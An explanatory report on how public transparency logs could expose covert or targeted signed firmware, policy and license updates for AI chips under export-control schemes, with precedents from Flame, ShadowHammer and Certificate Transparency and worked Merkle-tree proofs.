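# Transparency Logs for AI Chip Firmware, Policy and License Updates

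## What do signed updates control on an AI chip, and how could one be issued secretly?

A transparency log is a public list that accepts new entries and lets anyone detect changes to old ones. Browser makers already use such logs to catch wrongly issued website certificates, and some software makers publish their releases in them. A log for AI chips, the processors on which developers train and run AI models, is still a proposal. It would aim to expose files that someone with a valid key had signed for a chip without telling the public.

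Every AI chip runs firmware, low-level code that starts and controls the chip and that the owner normally cannot alter. The manufacturer signs this code, and a well-protected chip will load only code signed this way. Researchers have also proposed two other kinds of signed file, policies and licenses. A policy would set rules that the chip enforces, such as a limit on how its owner may use it. A license would let one particular chip operate for a set time or amount of work. In this report, "update" means any of these three kinds of signed file. A covert update is one signed and installed without public notice, and a targeted update goes only to chosen chips or customers.

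The motive for policies and licenses is mostly export control. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, argued that smugglers already evade American limits on AI chip sales, and that a security module on each chip could stop it from operating without current firmware and a current license. Chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already have many of the necessary features for other reasons, and the report estimated that the remaining work would take 18 months to four years. It also said that none of this requires secret monitoring or back doors. But a mechanism that lets a regulator disable a smuggled chip can also disable a lawful one if the instruction carries a valid signature, so the owner's protection depends on knowing what the key holders sign.

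### What a chip checks before it runs anything

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length number called the file's hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but even the smallest change to it gives an unrelated one. If the function is sound, nobody can find two files with the same hash. To create a digital signature, the signer applies a private key to the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key approved exactly this file.

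A file's signature provides no information about other files. If a manufacturer signs one firmware image on Monday and a different one on Tuesday, both signatures are equally valid, and a chip that receives Tuesday's image cannot detect from it that Monday's exists. Most of the trouble with covert updates arises because signing leaves no public record.

Secure boot checks for the maker's signature at start-up and blocks code that lacks it. Nvidia's H100 has a separate device that authenticates the firmware before the chip may boot from it, according to a product brief quoted in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024). *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the most common physical attack on secure boot, in which someone swaps the firmware and then disturbs the chip's voltage at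 the exact moment of the check, so that a bad signature passes. That attack requires physical access to each chip, whereas a covert update with a valid signature needs no tampering and works on any number of chips.

Rollback protection is meant to stop an owner from reinstalling old, buggy firmware whose signature is still valid. The chip keeps a counter that can only increase, and it rejects any image whose version number is below the counter. The counter only sets a minimum version, so, as Petrie points out, a flawed release stays usable indefinitely on any chip whose counter never moved past it. A secret image also passes this check if its signer gives it a high enough version number.

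Attestation lets outsiders check what a chip is running. The chip signs a report on its firmware and settings with its own private key, and the manufacturer keeps a list of the matching public keys. An outsider compares the report with a reference value, the published hash of the firmware that should be there. The check is therefore only as reliable as the list of reference values. If the manufacturer writes the list of reference values and has also signed a covert image, it can add that image's hash to the copy one customer sees, so that the image passes the check.

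### Offline licensing

The idea of using renewable licenses to switch chips on came from two January 2024 reports, the CNAS report and one from the RAND Corporation. Petrie proposed a minimal version that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update, even to chips it had already sold. He guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six.

A license in this design is a small file with three fields: the ID of the chip it is for, an ID of its own, and the number of clock cycles it allows. The regulator signs it. Petrie's example grants 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in a little under six days. After secure boot, the chip goes through these steps:

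1. It looks in its permanent memory for a license and makes four checks. The chip ID must match its own, the license ID must exceed the largest it has used before, the allowance must be reasonable (a negative number is not), and the signature must match the regulator's public key.
2. If no license passes, the chip returns an error, requests a license and does no computation.
3. If one passes, the chip records the license ID, so that nobody can use the same license twice, and adds the allowed cycles to a meter.
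4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts and goes back to the first step.

The chips don't need a network connection for any of this. An owner could collect the IDs of offline chips, email them to the regulator and load the licenses it sends back.

The regulator's public key is stored in the firmware image, where the maker's signature protects it from tampering. The regulator therefore depends on the maker, because anyone who can sign firmware can bypass the regulator by signing an image that contains a different regulator's key or skips the license check. A later design, proposed in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), prevents this by placing thousands of small security blocks throughout the chip. Each block has the public key hardwired into its circuits and requires a license for a random number it has just generated. Someone who stole the private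 key could still produce unlimited valid licenses. The paper's first countermeasure is a requirement that a quorum of independent parties cooperate to use the keys.

In the 2024 design, every license names one chip, so every license is a targeted update and a secret one looks like any other. Even a secret license with a tiny allowance could do harm, because the chip accepts only a license ID higher than any it has used. If the license had the highest possible ID, the chip could not accept another one. A thief or a resentful employee could use such a license to disable a competitor's machines, provided the file reached those machines through the normal channel.

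### Rules that several parties sign

A license of this kind only switches a chip on or off. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposal to check the chip's work against rules that the parties to an agreement can update. A small, auditable "guarantee processor" would do the checking, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure that also holds the AI chip. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned a three-part study of the idea in which the intended users include rival states, none of which will let another write the rules alone.

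In the scheme described in the technical part, the guarantee processor holds the public keys of n parties and accepts an update if at least k of them have signed it. Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode hashes the firmware and checks each attached signature against the hash, skipping signers who are not on the list or have already been counted. It returns "true" at the k-th valid signature. Different kinds of update can need different majorities, and an update can itself change the list of signers or the value of k. Requiring k signatures is more secure than relying on a single key because a thief has to steal k keys. But it doesn't stop k parties from signing two different files and publishing only one, because the routine has no input other than the file it receives.

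Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, worry about majorities for another reason: a controlling bloc could pass rules that throttle whichever type of chip a particular rival mostly uses. They expect major states to hold out for a veto, and so they work mainly with a small set of approvers who must all sign. (Under a k-of-n vote a state needs n − k + 1 votes to block an update by itself. They write n − k, which is one too few.)

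New rules achieve little if owners can decline to install them. In the international report's basic configuration, each update expires after a set period, such as three months, and the chip then locks unless its owner has installed a successor. The technical report describes a second method, in which the chip needs periodic licenses that each set a minimum firmware version, and a chip with older firmware stops working. An owner can then ignore a new rule until the current license expires, which takes up to three months if licenses last three months.

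Either method takes away the owner's simplest defense against a suspicious update, leaving it uninstalled. Suppose a license for one chip requires at least version 9, and the only version 9 its owner receives is a doctored one. The owner must install it or lose the use of the chip.

#### The secret extension

Limited lifetimes are also risky, because every chip locks if negotiations over the next update fail. Worse, an approver that had found a way around the mechanism on its own chips could refuse to sign and so disable everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie therefore let some fraction of the approvers, possibly just one, extend the life of the current version, but an approver that wanted to cheat would use this same power.

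Suppose there are three approvers, A, B and C, and any one of them can sign an extension. Version 7 is about to expire. Because of new evidence of danger, all three sign version 8, which has tighter rules, and B and C install it on all their chips. A also secretly signs an extension of version 7 and loads it onto chips in some of its own data centers. Those chips accept the extension because it has a valid signature from an authorized approver, its version number is not below their counter (which was never raised to 8), and it has months left before it expires. They have no way to detect that version 8 exists.

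One of Aarne and Petrie's partial remedies is to require more signatures for an extension, but this mostly replaces one risk with another. If m of n approvers must sign, then m of them can secretly collude, and n − m + 1 of them can blackmail the rest by refusing to sign. These two numbers always add up to n + 1, so making collusion harder makes blackmail easier. If two of three approvers must sign, for example, any two can do either.

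Attestation with rollback protection would also help, since it would reveal which version each chip runs. But it covers only the chips that respond. A state could claim that some of its chips were lost in transit when it had smuggled them to a secret data center.

One remedy is to restrict signing itself by keeping each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor. The processor would add a serial number or time stamp to everything it signed and would not sign two conflicting updates. Aarne and Petrie leave how this would work to further research.

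As Petrie and Aarne remark, a party can prove that it signed an update by producing the signature, but proving that it did not sign one would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the private key. A single forgotten copy of the key would invalidate the proof. A transparency log makes this proof unnecessary if chips ignore every signature that isn't in the public log.

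#### What owners should get in return

In *flexHEG*, a February 2025 talk, Dalrymple (2025) described a bargain between a governing authority and the hardware's owner. The authority may restrict availability, meaning that it may stop the hardware from running certain computations. In exchange, the owner must be able to trust that only openly disclosed policies restrict availability, and that the authority has no "secret lever" for shutting down somebody's operation. Policies would be public only "to a certain extent", because some might include confidential data, for instance for security evaluations. The authority should also be able to change them quickly, maybe every ten minutes, so that the mechanism can be used in an emergency.

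These demands conflict. An update every ten minutes comes to more than 52,000 a year, far too many for people to read individually, and most readers can't see the confidential parts. Dalrymple compares the update mechanism to a smart contract, a program that runs on a public blockchain, which suggests some kind of public record. He does not specify how an owner would check that all policies have been disclosed, so the owner would have to trust that none are secret.

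### Three precedents

Ordinary computers and phones have already been through versions of this.

Flame, targeted malware discovered in 2012, spread partly by abusing Windows Update, which Kaspersky's *Flame* called the most interesting of its methods. *Flame Spoofed the Windows Update Mechanism to Infect Computers* (Prince, 2012) reported that an infected machine intercepted its neighbor's connection to the update service and sent back a fake update. Microsoft (2012) acknowledged that some of Flame's components carried signatures that made them look like Microsoft's own products.

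The attackers did not need inside access to Microsoft's signing systems. Microsoft's *Flame malware collision attack explained* (2012) traces the forgery to a service that issued licensing certificates to business customers and still used MD5, an old hash function for which people can construct two inputs with the same hash. The attackers predicted the serial number and dates of a certificate that the service was about to issue. They then built a second certificate with the same MD5 hash but without the field that would have made newer versions of Windows reject it for signing code. Microsoft's signature on the first certificate was therefore also valid for the second. Microsoft then invalidated the service's entire certificate hierarchy and moved licensing to a separate root that Windows does not trust for signing code. Designers of chip licenses could use a separate root from the start,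 one that the chip does not trust for signing code.

At the computer maker ASUS, by contrast, the malicious files carried the company's own signatures. Kaspersky's *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019) disclosed that between June and November 2018 attackers had distributed doctored versions of the company's automatic update tool from official ASUS servers. More than 57,000 users of Kaspersky's security software installed one, and Kaspersky estimated that the total might exceed a million. To target only a few computers, the code compared each one's network hardware addresses with a built-in list, downloaded a second stage if it found a match, and otherwise stayed silent. Investigators recovered just over 600 target addresses.

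How the attackers obtained the signatures remains uncertain. Kaspersky (2019) judged that they had either copied ASUS's signing certificates or misused a machine on the ASUS network that held them. Its fuller report explains that revocation was painful because the same two certificates had signed at least 3,000 legitimate files. A month after Kaspersky's warning, ASUS was still releasing new software under one of them. An early hint came in September 2018, when a Reddit user asked about a "critical" ASUS update with no name and a release date of March 2015, and the company's account recommended a virus scan. If ASUS computers had accepted only updates with an entry in a public log, the company could have checked the log and found files in its own name that it had never built.

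In the third case, the government asked openly. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) is almost a specification for a targeted update. It concerned a work iPhone used by one of the attackers in the 2015 San Bernardino shooting. The order required Apple to help the FBI bypass the function that erases the phone after too many wrong passcodes, submit passcodes electronically, and try them without any added delay. It suggested that Apple do this with a signed software file containing the phone's unique identifier, so that the file would load only on that phone. A chip license has the same form, with a chip ID in place of the phone's identifier.

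Apple fought the order, but the court never ruled on the merits. The government found another way into the phone and withdrew on March 28, 2016, and the judge vacated the order the next day, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*.

In *Apple, FBI, and Software Transparency* (Freedom to Tinker, 2016), the computer scientist Bryan Ford found it striking that the public knew about the order at all, since governments had made comparable demands under seal. He argued that signed automatic updates give nearly every modern device a ready-made back door. Makers can keep a private key in special hardware so that nobody can copy it, but this doesn't stop a government from ordering a maker to sign an update with that key and keep the order secret.

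Ford proposed that each device accept an update only if it was signed by both the maker and a threshold number of independent witnesses spread over several countries. The witnesses could not tell whether an image contained a back door, but they would notice two different images both labeled 11.2.1, or an 11.2.1.1 that very few customers received. Experts could then analyze the suspicious image. Devices would still accept a back door in a release sent to every customer, but its author would risk discovery.

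He also insisted that the check has to come before installation. Software that is already running can disable whatever would have reported it, and whoever holds the device can keep it offline. This applies even more strongly to AI chips, because the FBI held only one phone, while a data center owner holds thousands of chips and controls their network. In the secret-extension case, the owner is also the one cheating.

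A covert update can therefore harm the chip's owner by tightening a restriction or enabling spying, or it can favor the owner by loosening a restriction at the expense of everyone who relied on it. Which to expect depends on who can sign updates.

| Who issues the update | How they get a valid signature | What they could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Thief of a key | Copies the private key, misuses a machine that holds it, or forges a signature | With the maker's key, firmware that skips the license check or leaks the owner's data. With the regulator's key, unlimited licenses for smuggled chips |
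| Insider at the maker or regulator | Signs an extra file in the course of normal work, or hides a flaw in an ordinary release | A bribe from a buyer who wants unrestricted chips, or the means to sabotage one customer |
| Compelled maker | Obeys a government order that may forbid disclosure | For the maker, only relief from penalties. For the government, a way into one customer's machines or the power to stop them |
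| Regulator | Uses its own key | Leverage over a single company or country through a harsher policy or shorter licenses, or a quiet exemption for a favored user |
| Group of approvers | Enough members sign together; for an extension, one may be enough | Old, looser rules on their own chips while rivals obey the new ones, or a throttle on the chips of a state outside the group |

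## How does an append-only log prove that an entry is present and that none was changed?

Transparency logs grew out of a 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. Certificate authorities sign certificates, the files web browsers use to check which public key belongs to which website. Browsers accepted DigiNotar's signature on a certificate for any site, even one that had never been its customer.

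*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) traced the attack on DigiNotar for the Dutch government. An intruder entered the company's outer network on June 17, reached the servers that sign certificates on July 1 and issued the first rogue certificate on July 10. DigiNotar noticed the break-in on July 19 and revoked the rogue certificates it knew about, but it missed one for Google's sites. Somebody posted that certificate publicly on August 28. By then attackers had spent weeks using it to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 people, almost all in Iran.

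The investigators identified 531 rogue certificates but could not say whether the list was complete. DigiNotar had kept its logs on servers the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with the logs, so the absence of suspicious entries could not rule out more rogue certificates. Investigators of a covert update would face the same problem.

Laurie's article *Certificate Transparency*, about the system he helped design at Google, begins with this attack. The IETF, which writes technical standards for the internet, published the design in June 2013 as RFC 6962, also titled *Certificate Transparency*. It called for "publicly auditable, append-only, untrusted logs" of all certificates. A 2021 revision by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, RFC 9162, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, explains the mathematics in more detail, though working logs have mostly kept to the 2013 design.

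The system has four roles. A submitter, usually the certificate authority, sends in entries. The log's operator adds them and regularly signs a checkpoint, a statement of the log's current size and root hash. A verifier, such as a browser, checks the evidence that a particular certificate is in the log. A monitor reads every entry and looks for ones that should not be there. Google, for example, can look for certificates that it never requested for its own sites.

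With AI chips, the maker or regulator would submit updates, the chip could be the verifier, and chip owners or foreign governments might act as monitors. According to Transparency.dev, a site from a Google engineering team, a thief who has stolen a software maker's signing key must also publish the illicit release in the log to get it accepted.

### Building the tree

An operator could simply publish the whole list, but then every verifier would have to download all of it to find one entry. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining the hashes of all the entries, two at a time, into a single root hash. Here is one for a log of eight entries, d0 to d7:

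```
                     root
               /              \
            x                    y
          /   \                /   \
        p       q            r       s
       / \     / \          / \     / \
     h0   h1 h2   h3      h4   h5 h6   h7
     |    |  |    |       |    |  |    |
     d0   d1 d2   d3      d4   d5 d6   d7
```

In the formulas below, H is the hash function, ‖ joins two byte strings end to end, and 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes with values zero and one.

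1. Hash each entry with a zero byte in front. The first of these leaf hashes is h0 = H(0x00 ‖ d0), and the last is h7 = H(0x00 ‖ d7).
2. Join neighboring leaf hashes in pairs and hash each pair with a one byte in front: p = H(0x01 ‖ h0 ‖ h1), and likewise for q, r and s.
3. Do the same with those four results: x = H(0x01 ‖ p ‖ q) and y = H(0x01 ‖ r ‖ s).
4. Join the last two: root = H(0x01 ‖ x ‖ y).

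With SHA-256, a standard hash function, the root is 32 bytes long no matter how many entries it covers. Changing one letter of d2 changes h2, and therefore q, x and the root.

The number of entries in a log is rarely a power of two, such as eight. For other sizes, the list splits at the largest power of two smaller than its length. A list of six splits into the first four and the last two, so its root is H(0x01 ‖ x ‖ r).

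The two prefixes stop anyone from passing off an entry as a pair of hashes, or the reverse. Suppose the formulas had no prefixes, and a corrupt regulator logged an entry d5 that was 64 bytes of apparent gibberish. The first 32 bytes are really the hash of a secret license, and the other 32 are arbitrary. The hash of d5 is then also the hash of a "pair" whose left half is the secret license's hash. The regulator could give a chip a chain of hashes leading from the secret license up to the genuine root, while monitors saw only the gibberish. With the prefixes, the same 64 bytes have one hash as an entry and a different one as a pair, so the chain breaks. (The checking routine in RFC 9162 would also reject this particular trick because the chain is one hash too long for a log of that size.)

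### Proving that an entry is present

Suppose a verifier has the entry d5 and a signed checkpoint with the root, and wants to know whether d5 is in the log. The inclusion proof is a list of three hashes: h4, s and x. The verifier:

1. computes h5 = H(0x00 ‖ d5) from its own copy of the entry,
2. combines it with the first hash in the proof to get r = H(0x01 ‖ h4 ‖ h5),
3. combines that with the second to get y = H(0x01 ‖ r ‖ s),
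4. combines that with the third to get H(0x01 ‖ x ‖ y), and compares the result with the root in the checkpoint.

The entry's position determines which side each hash goes on. Five is 101 in binary. From right to left, each 1 means that the hash from the proof goes on the left, and each 0 means that it goes on the right.

If the two roots match, d5 is in the log. To fake a match for an entry that isn't there, a forger would have to find a second input with the same hash as one already in the tree, which is infeasible if the hash function is sound. The verifier never sees the other seven entries and doesn't have to trust whoever supplied the proof.

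### Proving that nothing was changed

To check whether the operator has rewritten d2, a reader needs two checkpoints and a consistency proof between them, because an inclusion proof for d5 does not reveal changes to d2.

Suppose the log had six entries yesterday and has eight today. The consistency proof consists of r, s and x. Yesterday's root should equal H(0x01 ‖ x ‖ r). For today's root, the reader first computes y = H(0x01 ‖ r ‖ s) and then H(0x01 ‖ x ‖ y). Both calculations use x and r, which together cover all six of yesterday's entries, so if the results match the two roots, today's log begins with the same six entries in the same order. If the operator had altered d2, the new tree would contain a different x, and no single value of x would give both roots.

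Laurie and colleagues show that a consistency proof for a log of n entries needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes. For a log that grows from three entries to seven, the proof needs four hashes, the maximum for n = 7.

An operator who has changed or removed earlier entries can't produce a valid proof. A reader who kept the old entries can then publish them with the two checkpoints, and the operator's signatures on those checkpoints make the change hard to deny.

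### How large the proofs would be for AI chips

Suppose a regulator issues four licenses a year to each of three million chips and logs every one. That makes 12 million entries in the first year. Since 2²⁴ is about 16.8 million, an inclusion proof needs at most 24 hashes, or 768 bytes with SHA-256. Each doubling of the log adds only one more hash. If the number of chips stays the same, the proofs grow like this:

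| Years of operation | Entries in the log | Largest inclusion proof | Limit for a consistency proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 million | 24 hashes, 768 bytes | 25 hashes, 800 bytes |
| 2 | 24 million | 25 hashes, 800 bytes | 26 hashes, 832 bytes |
| 5 | 60 million | 26 hashes, 832 bytes | 27 hashes, 864 bytes |
| 10 | 120 million | 27 hashes, 864 bytes | 28 hashes, 896 bytes |

Much shorter licenses would make little difference to the size of an inclusion proof. Petrie's 2024 example license lasts a little under six days, so a chip in constant use would need about 63 a year. After ten years the log would hold about 1.9 billion entries, and an inclusion proof would take at most 31 hashes, or 992 bytes.

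A monitor does more work because it must read every entry. In the 12-million-entry log, the leaf hashes alone take up 384 megabytes, and rebuilding the tree from the entries takes just under 24 million hash calculations, both of which an ordinary laptop can handle.

### Promises and proofs

Web browsers mostly don't check inclusion proofs. In Certificate Transparency, a log answers each submission at once with a signed promise to add the entry later, called a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), so that certificate authorities don't have to wait while a busy log rebuilds its tree. The authority puts the SCT into the certificate, and the browser checks only the signature on the SCT. The log must then add the entry within the maximum merge delay, which is conventionally 24 hours.

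During that time, a rogue certificate can be in use while monitors cannot see it. According to RFC 9162, this gap can last up to twice the merge delay, or two days, because the log may also serve a checkpoint that is already one merge delay old. That limit assumes the operator adds entries on time, but *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) reports that important logs have missed the deadline several times.

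A browser can later check whether the log's operator kept a signed promise to add an entry by requesting an inclusion proof, although the request tells the operator which site the user visited. An offline chip can't make that request. If it accepted promises, a corrupt operator could sign one for a secret license and never add the entry. Only someone who held the promise could expose this, and in a case like the secret extension, the holder would be the cheating owner.

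An offline chip therefore needs to receive the inclusion proof together with the license. Valsorda, a cryptographer who designs transparency logs, shows in *Building a Transparent Keyserver* that the proof can consist of just the entry's position, the list of hashes and a signed checkpoint. The receiving software checks it with the log's public key, much as it would check an ordinary signature, and doesn't contact the log. Valsorda notes that most newer logs, other than those for certificates, work this way. Sigsum, a project that logs signed software hashes, ruled out promises to log an entry later in an early design document, which states that nobody should treat an entry as logged until they have a proof. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, is a proposed internet standard for encoding the proofs compactly.

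Waiting for a proof slightly delays sending out the license. Sunlight, a newer program for running certificate logs, adds entries once a second and doesn't reply to a submitter until the entry is in the tree. According to its announcement, *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API*, the reply takes about 0.7 seconds on average and 1.5 at most. That delay hardly matters for a license that lasts three months, or even for a policy that changes every ten minutes.

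Chip designers couldn't just copy the newest web format, however, because its signed reply doesn't prove that the entry is already in the log. The reply includes the entry's position, but DeBlasio (2025), in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, explains that a log could assign the position first and publish the entry afterward. Chrome allows these logs up to a minute to publish, so the reply is still a promise, though with a much shorter deadline than before.

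### Tiles and the cost of running a log

The proofs work as they did in 2013, but in 2025 and 2026 large operators changed how they serve them. A log of the original kind keeps its entries in a database and computes a separate answer to each request. Let's Encrypt, the nonprofit that issues most of the web's certificates, was paying close to a million dollars a year to run such logs in the cloud, according to Aas. Each half-year of entries took up 7 to 10 terabytes, and one test log failed when its database reached a size limit. Monitors that tried to download everything overloaded the servers. Limiting their download speed kept the servers running, but bad certificates, which the logs exist to expose, then took longer to find.

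A tiled log stores the tree as ordinary files called tiles, each with up to 256 hashes or entries. A full tile never changes, so any web server or cache can serve copies. Transparency.dev's *Tile-Based Transparency Logs* explains that readers fetch the tiles they need and assemble the proofs themselves. Since 256 is 2⁸, one tile of hashes covers eight levels of the tree. A proof covering the chip log's 24 levels would need three tiles of at most 8 kilobytes each, plus sometimes a couple more from the newest edge of the tree. The regulator's server could fetch the tiles, assemble the proof and send the chip only the resulting 768 bytes.

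Let's Encrypt tested tiled logs for a year. McPherrin (2025), in *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight*, reports that a single server comfortably handled all writes for each log. Valsorda, in *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log*, says that his company spends $10,000 a year, including hardware and bandwidth, to run a log that browsers trust, and that tiles cut the bandwidth by almost 80 percent.

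It is less clear how much of the saving comes from the tiles. The certificate search service MerkleMap refuses to support them, and its *Static Certificate Transparency* disputes the million-dollar figure. It estimates that a database for Let's Encrypt's old logs should cost at most $200,000 a year on Amazon's cloud and under $20,000 on dedicated hardware. If the lower estimate is right, much of the gap between Let's Encrypt's bill and Valsorda's comes from cloud pricing. Valsorda's log is also smaller, with about 314 gibibytes of compressed data in June 2026.

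Adoption of tiled logs has been quick but uneven. Chrome began accepting them in March 2025, at first only if a certificate also had a promise from an old-style log. By November, DeBlasio (2025) was proposing in *Discussion* to drop that condition. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* page now lists its old-style logs as no longer in use. But a 2026 post, *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, found that most other certificate authorities still mainly used logs run by Google, DigiCert and Sectigo, including many of the older type.

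A license log for AI chips would be much smaller than a certificate log. The largest half-year section of a certificate log so far has held 1.93 billion entries, about 160 times what the chip log would collect in its first year, so hardware costs are unlikely to be an obstacle. Losing data would be a more serious problem. An operator can't restore last week's backup because, as Valsorda points out, that would roll the log back to an earlier state. Any reader with a newer checkpoint would then find that entries had disappeared, and could not tell an accident from a cover-up.

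### Limits of the proofs

An inclusion proof establishes that a particular file is at a particular position in the list behind a given root hash. A consistency proof establishes that the list behind a newer root begins with the whole list behind an older one. Both depend on the hash function, and if it failed as MD5 did in the Flame attack, forgers could fake the proofs. RFC 9162 does not let a log change its hash function during its lifetime. To replace the function, the operator must freeze the log and start a new one, and chips in the field would then need the new log's key.

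Neither proof shows that an entry is harmless. Firmware with a back door gets the same kind of inclusion proof as firmware without one, so somebody has to read the entry and object. On the web, monitors do this for certificates, and they have caught some bad ones and missed others.

The proofs also don't show that everyone is looking at the same list. An operator could keep two trees with different roots and give each audience valid proofs for its own tree. This split view is the main weakness of the 2013 design. The 2013 document describes its logs as "untrusted", but Laurie and colleagues concede that readers have to treat each log as a trusted third party until they can compare what they see.

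Finally, no proof can show that an unlogged signature does not exist. A monitor with a full copy of the log can confirm that a license isn't in it, but the regulator may still have signed that license. For years certificate authorities could openly issue certificates without logging them, since they had to log only those meant for browsers. According to DigiCert, Chrome's rules required them to start logging all their public website certificates by June 15, 2026. Honest authorities will follow the rule, but a certificate issued in violation of it would not appear in any log. DigiNotar's intruder would not have submitted the rogue Google certificate to a public log, so a log would have helped only if browsers had refused certificates that weren't in it.

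## How can outsiders be sure that everyone is shown the same log?

An operator can sign checkpoints for two different trees as easily as for one. Suppose a regulator runs the log of its own policies and licenses and wants one customer's chips to accept a special policy, m, that no monitor will ever see. The log has six entries so far, d0 to d5, and everybody has seen them. The operator then prepares two versions of what comes next:

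| | What monitors see | What the customer's chips see |
|---|---|---|
| First six entries | d0 to d5 | d0 to d5 |
| Seventh entry | d6, an ordinary license | m, the special policy |
| Eighth entry | d7, an ordinary license | d7, the same license |
| Signed checkpoint | size 8, root | size 8, root′ |

The trees share their first six entries, so they also share the hashes x and r from the earlier diagram. If hm is the leaf hash of m, the chips' tree has s′ = H(0x01 ‖ hm ‖ h7) where the monitors' tree has s. The operator sends the chips m with the inclusion proof h7, r, x. A chip computes s′, then y′ = H(0x01 ‖ r ‖ s′), then H(0x01 ‖ x ‖ y′), which matches the root′ in its signed checkpoint. If the chip has stored the six-entry checkpoint, the consistency proof r, s′, x shows that the new checkpoint extends it. A monitor makes the same checks with s in place of s′, and they also pass.

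Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020) point out in *Think Global, Act Local* that a split view is always possible as long as readers deal only with the operator's server. A better proof would not prevent this.

Once the two trees differ, no consistency proof can connect them, so the operator must keep a chip that has stored root′ on its private tree permanently and copy every later license the chip needs into that tree. A chip that doesn't store checkpoints is easier to fool, because the operator can show it the private tree once and return to the public one the next day. The two checkpoints also incriminate the operator if someone brings them together, because they give different roots for the same size and anyone can verify that the operator's key signed both.

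### Gossip

Gossip is the exchange of checkpoints among readers of a log. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues, 2015) describes how web browsers could gossip without a dedicated network. A browser would attach a checkpoint to its ordinary encrypted requests to websites, and each site would reply with a checkpoint it had received from someone else. Visitors to the same site could then exchange checkpoints without contacting each other.

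A browser that receives a checkpoint of a different size from its own asks the log for a consistency proof between the two. Once it has the proof, it keeps only the larger checkpoint, which will expose any conflict that the smaller one could. In a second version of the protocol, each message contains two checkpoints and the proof that connects them. This reduces requests to the log and makes it easier to assign blame. A bad proof on its own might come from the website or the log, but if two valid messages of this kind conflict, only the log's operator can be at fault.

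Chuat and colleagues had browsers share checkpoints instead of SCTs, the signed promises that accompany certificates, for efficiency and privacy. Each SCT belongs to one certificate, so sharing it reveals which site the user visited.

*Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2018), a draft IETF standard, proposed using SCTs anyway, to catch broken promises as well as split views. A browser would return each SCT to the site it came from, and the site would pass it to auditors. Browsers would also exchange checkpoints through websites, and users who trusted a particular auditor could report to it directly. An IETF review of an earlier version, *AD Review*, found that returning an SCT to its own site could reveal a user's movements, even though the site already knew about the original visit. If a user received an SCT in one place and reopened the browser in another, and the browser returned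 the SCT without a new visit, the site could link the two locations. The draft expired in July 2018 and never became a standard.

Gossip also requires changes to both browsers and websites, and websites gain little from making them. In 2020, Meiklejohn and colleagues repeated another researcher's assessment that gossip had "next to no deployment in the wild". *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) still classifies it as an academic proposal.

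### What browsers did instead

Browsers could request inclusion proofs instead, but Meiklejohn, DeBlasio and colleagues (2022) warn in *SoK* that the requests would together reveal a user's browsing history. To avoid this, two Chrome developers, signing as rsleevi and eranm (2015), designed a system in which Google would send browsers fresh checkpoints, and the browsers would fetch inclusion proofs through the domain name system, the internet's directory of site addresses. Treitz found that no major browser with a documented policy checks inclusion itself today.

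For years, Chrome's main protection was a rule that every certificate needed a promise from at least one log run by Google. *Chrome Removes "One Google Log" Requirement from Its CT Policy* (Ristić, 2022) reports that Google dropped the rule in April 2022, a year after Chrome began auditing a sample of promises. The audits first covered users who had opted in to Chrome's enhanced protection against dangerous sites, and *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing* (DeBlasio, 2021) announced a plan to extend them to everyone who had not switched that protection off.

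Chrome's team describes the check in a discussion begun by Wang (2022), *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?* For users with enhanced protection, Chrome uploads a small sample of certificates, promises and site names to Google. For users with the default settings, Chrome first makes a lookup that doesn't identify the exact certificate, and uploads the details only if Google has no record of a promise that it should know about. Users who have turned the protection off take no part.

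This sampling works for catching careless logs. In *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome* (Lehmkuhl 2024), a Chrome developer confirmed that Chrome samples one connection in 10,000 and that this had caught a log that missed its deadline. But if an attacker used a rogue certificate against one person for 100 connections, Chrome would have only about a 1 percent chance of sampling any of them. Another developer conceded in the same exchange that auditing isn't effective against a targeted attack. Sampling much more often would reduce privacy. Lehmkuhl had calculated that, because most traffic goes to popular sites, the default lookup usually hides the user's site among only about two likely candidates. Firefox and Safari have no such auditing, according to Treitz.

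Treitz also compared the two approaches with an automated proof tool and found that auditing, unlike gossip, can remove the need to trust a log. If an operator signs an SCT, a promise to log a certificate, but never adds the certificate to any tree, gossip can't detect it because the operator's checkpoints don't conflict. This gap matters less for AI chips, which don't have to accept such promises.

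Whether gossip would work for chips depends mostly on who benefits from the special policy. A customer whose chips got a harsher policy than everyone else's would want to find out, and its staff could read a 32-byte root to a monitor over the phone. There are few enough large data center owners that they could do this regularly. But in the secret-extension case, the cheating owner won't report anything, and its chips can report only through the owner's network.

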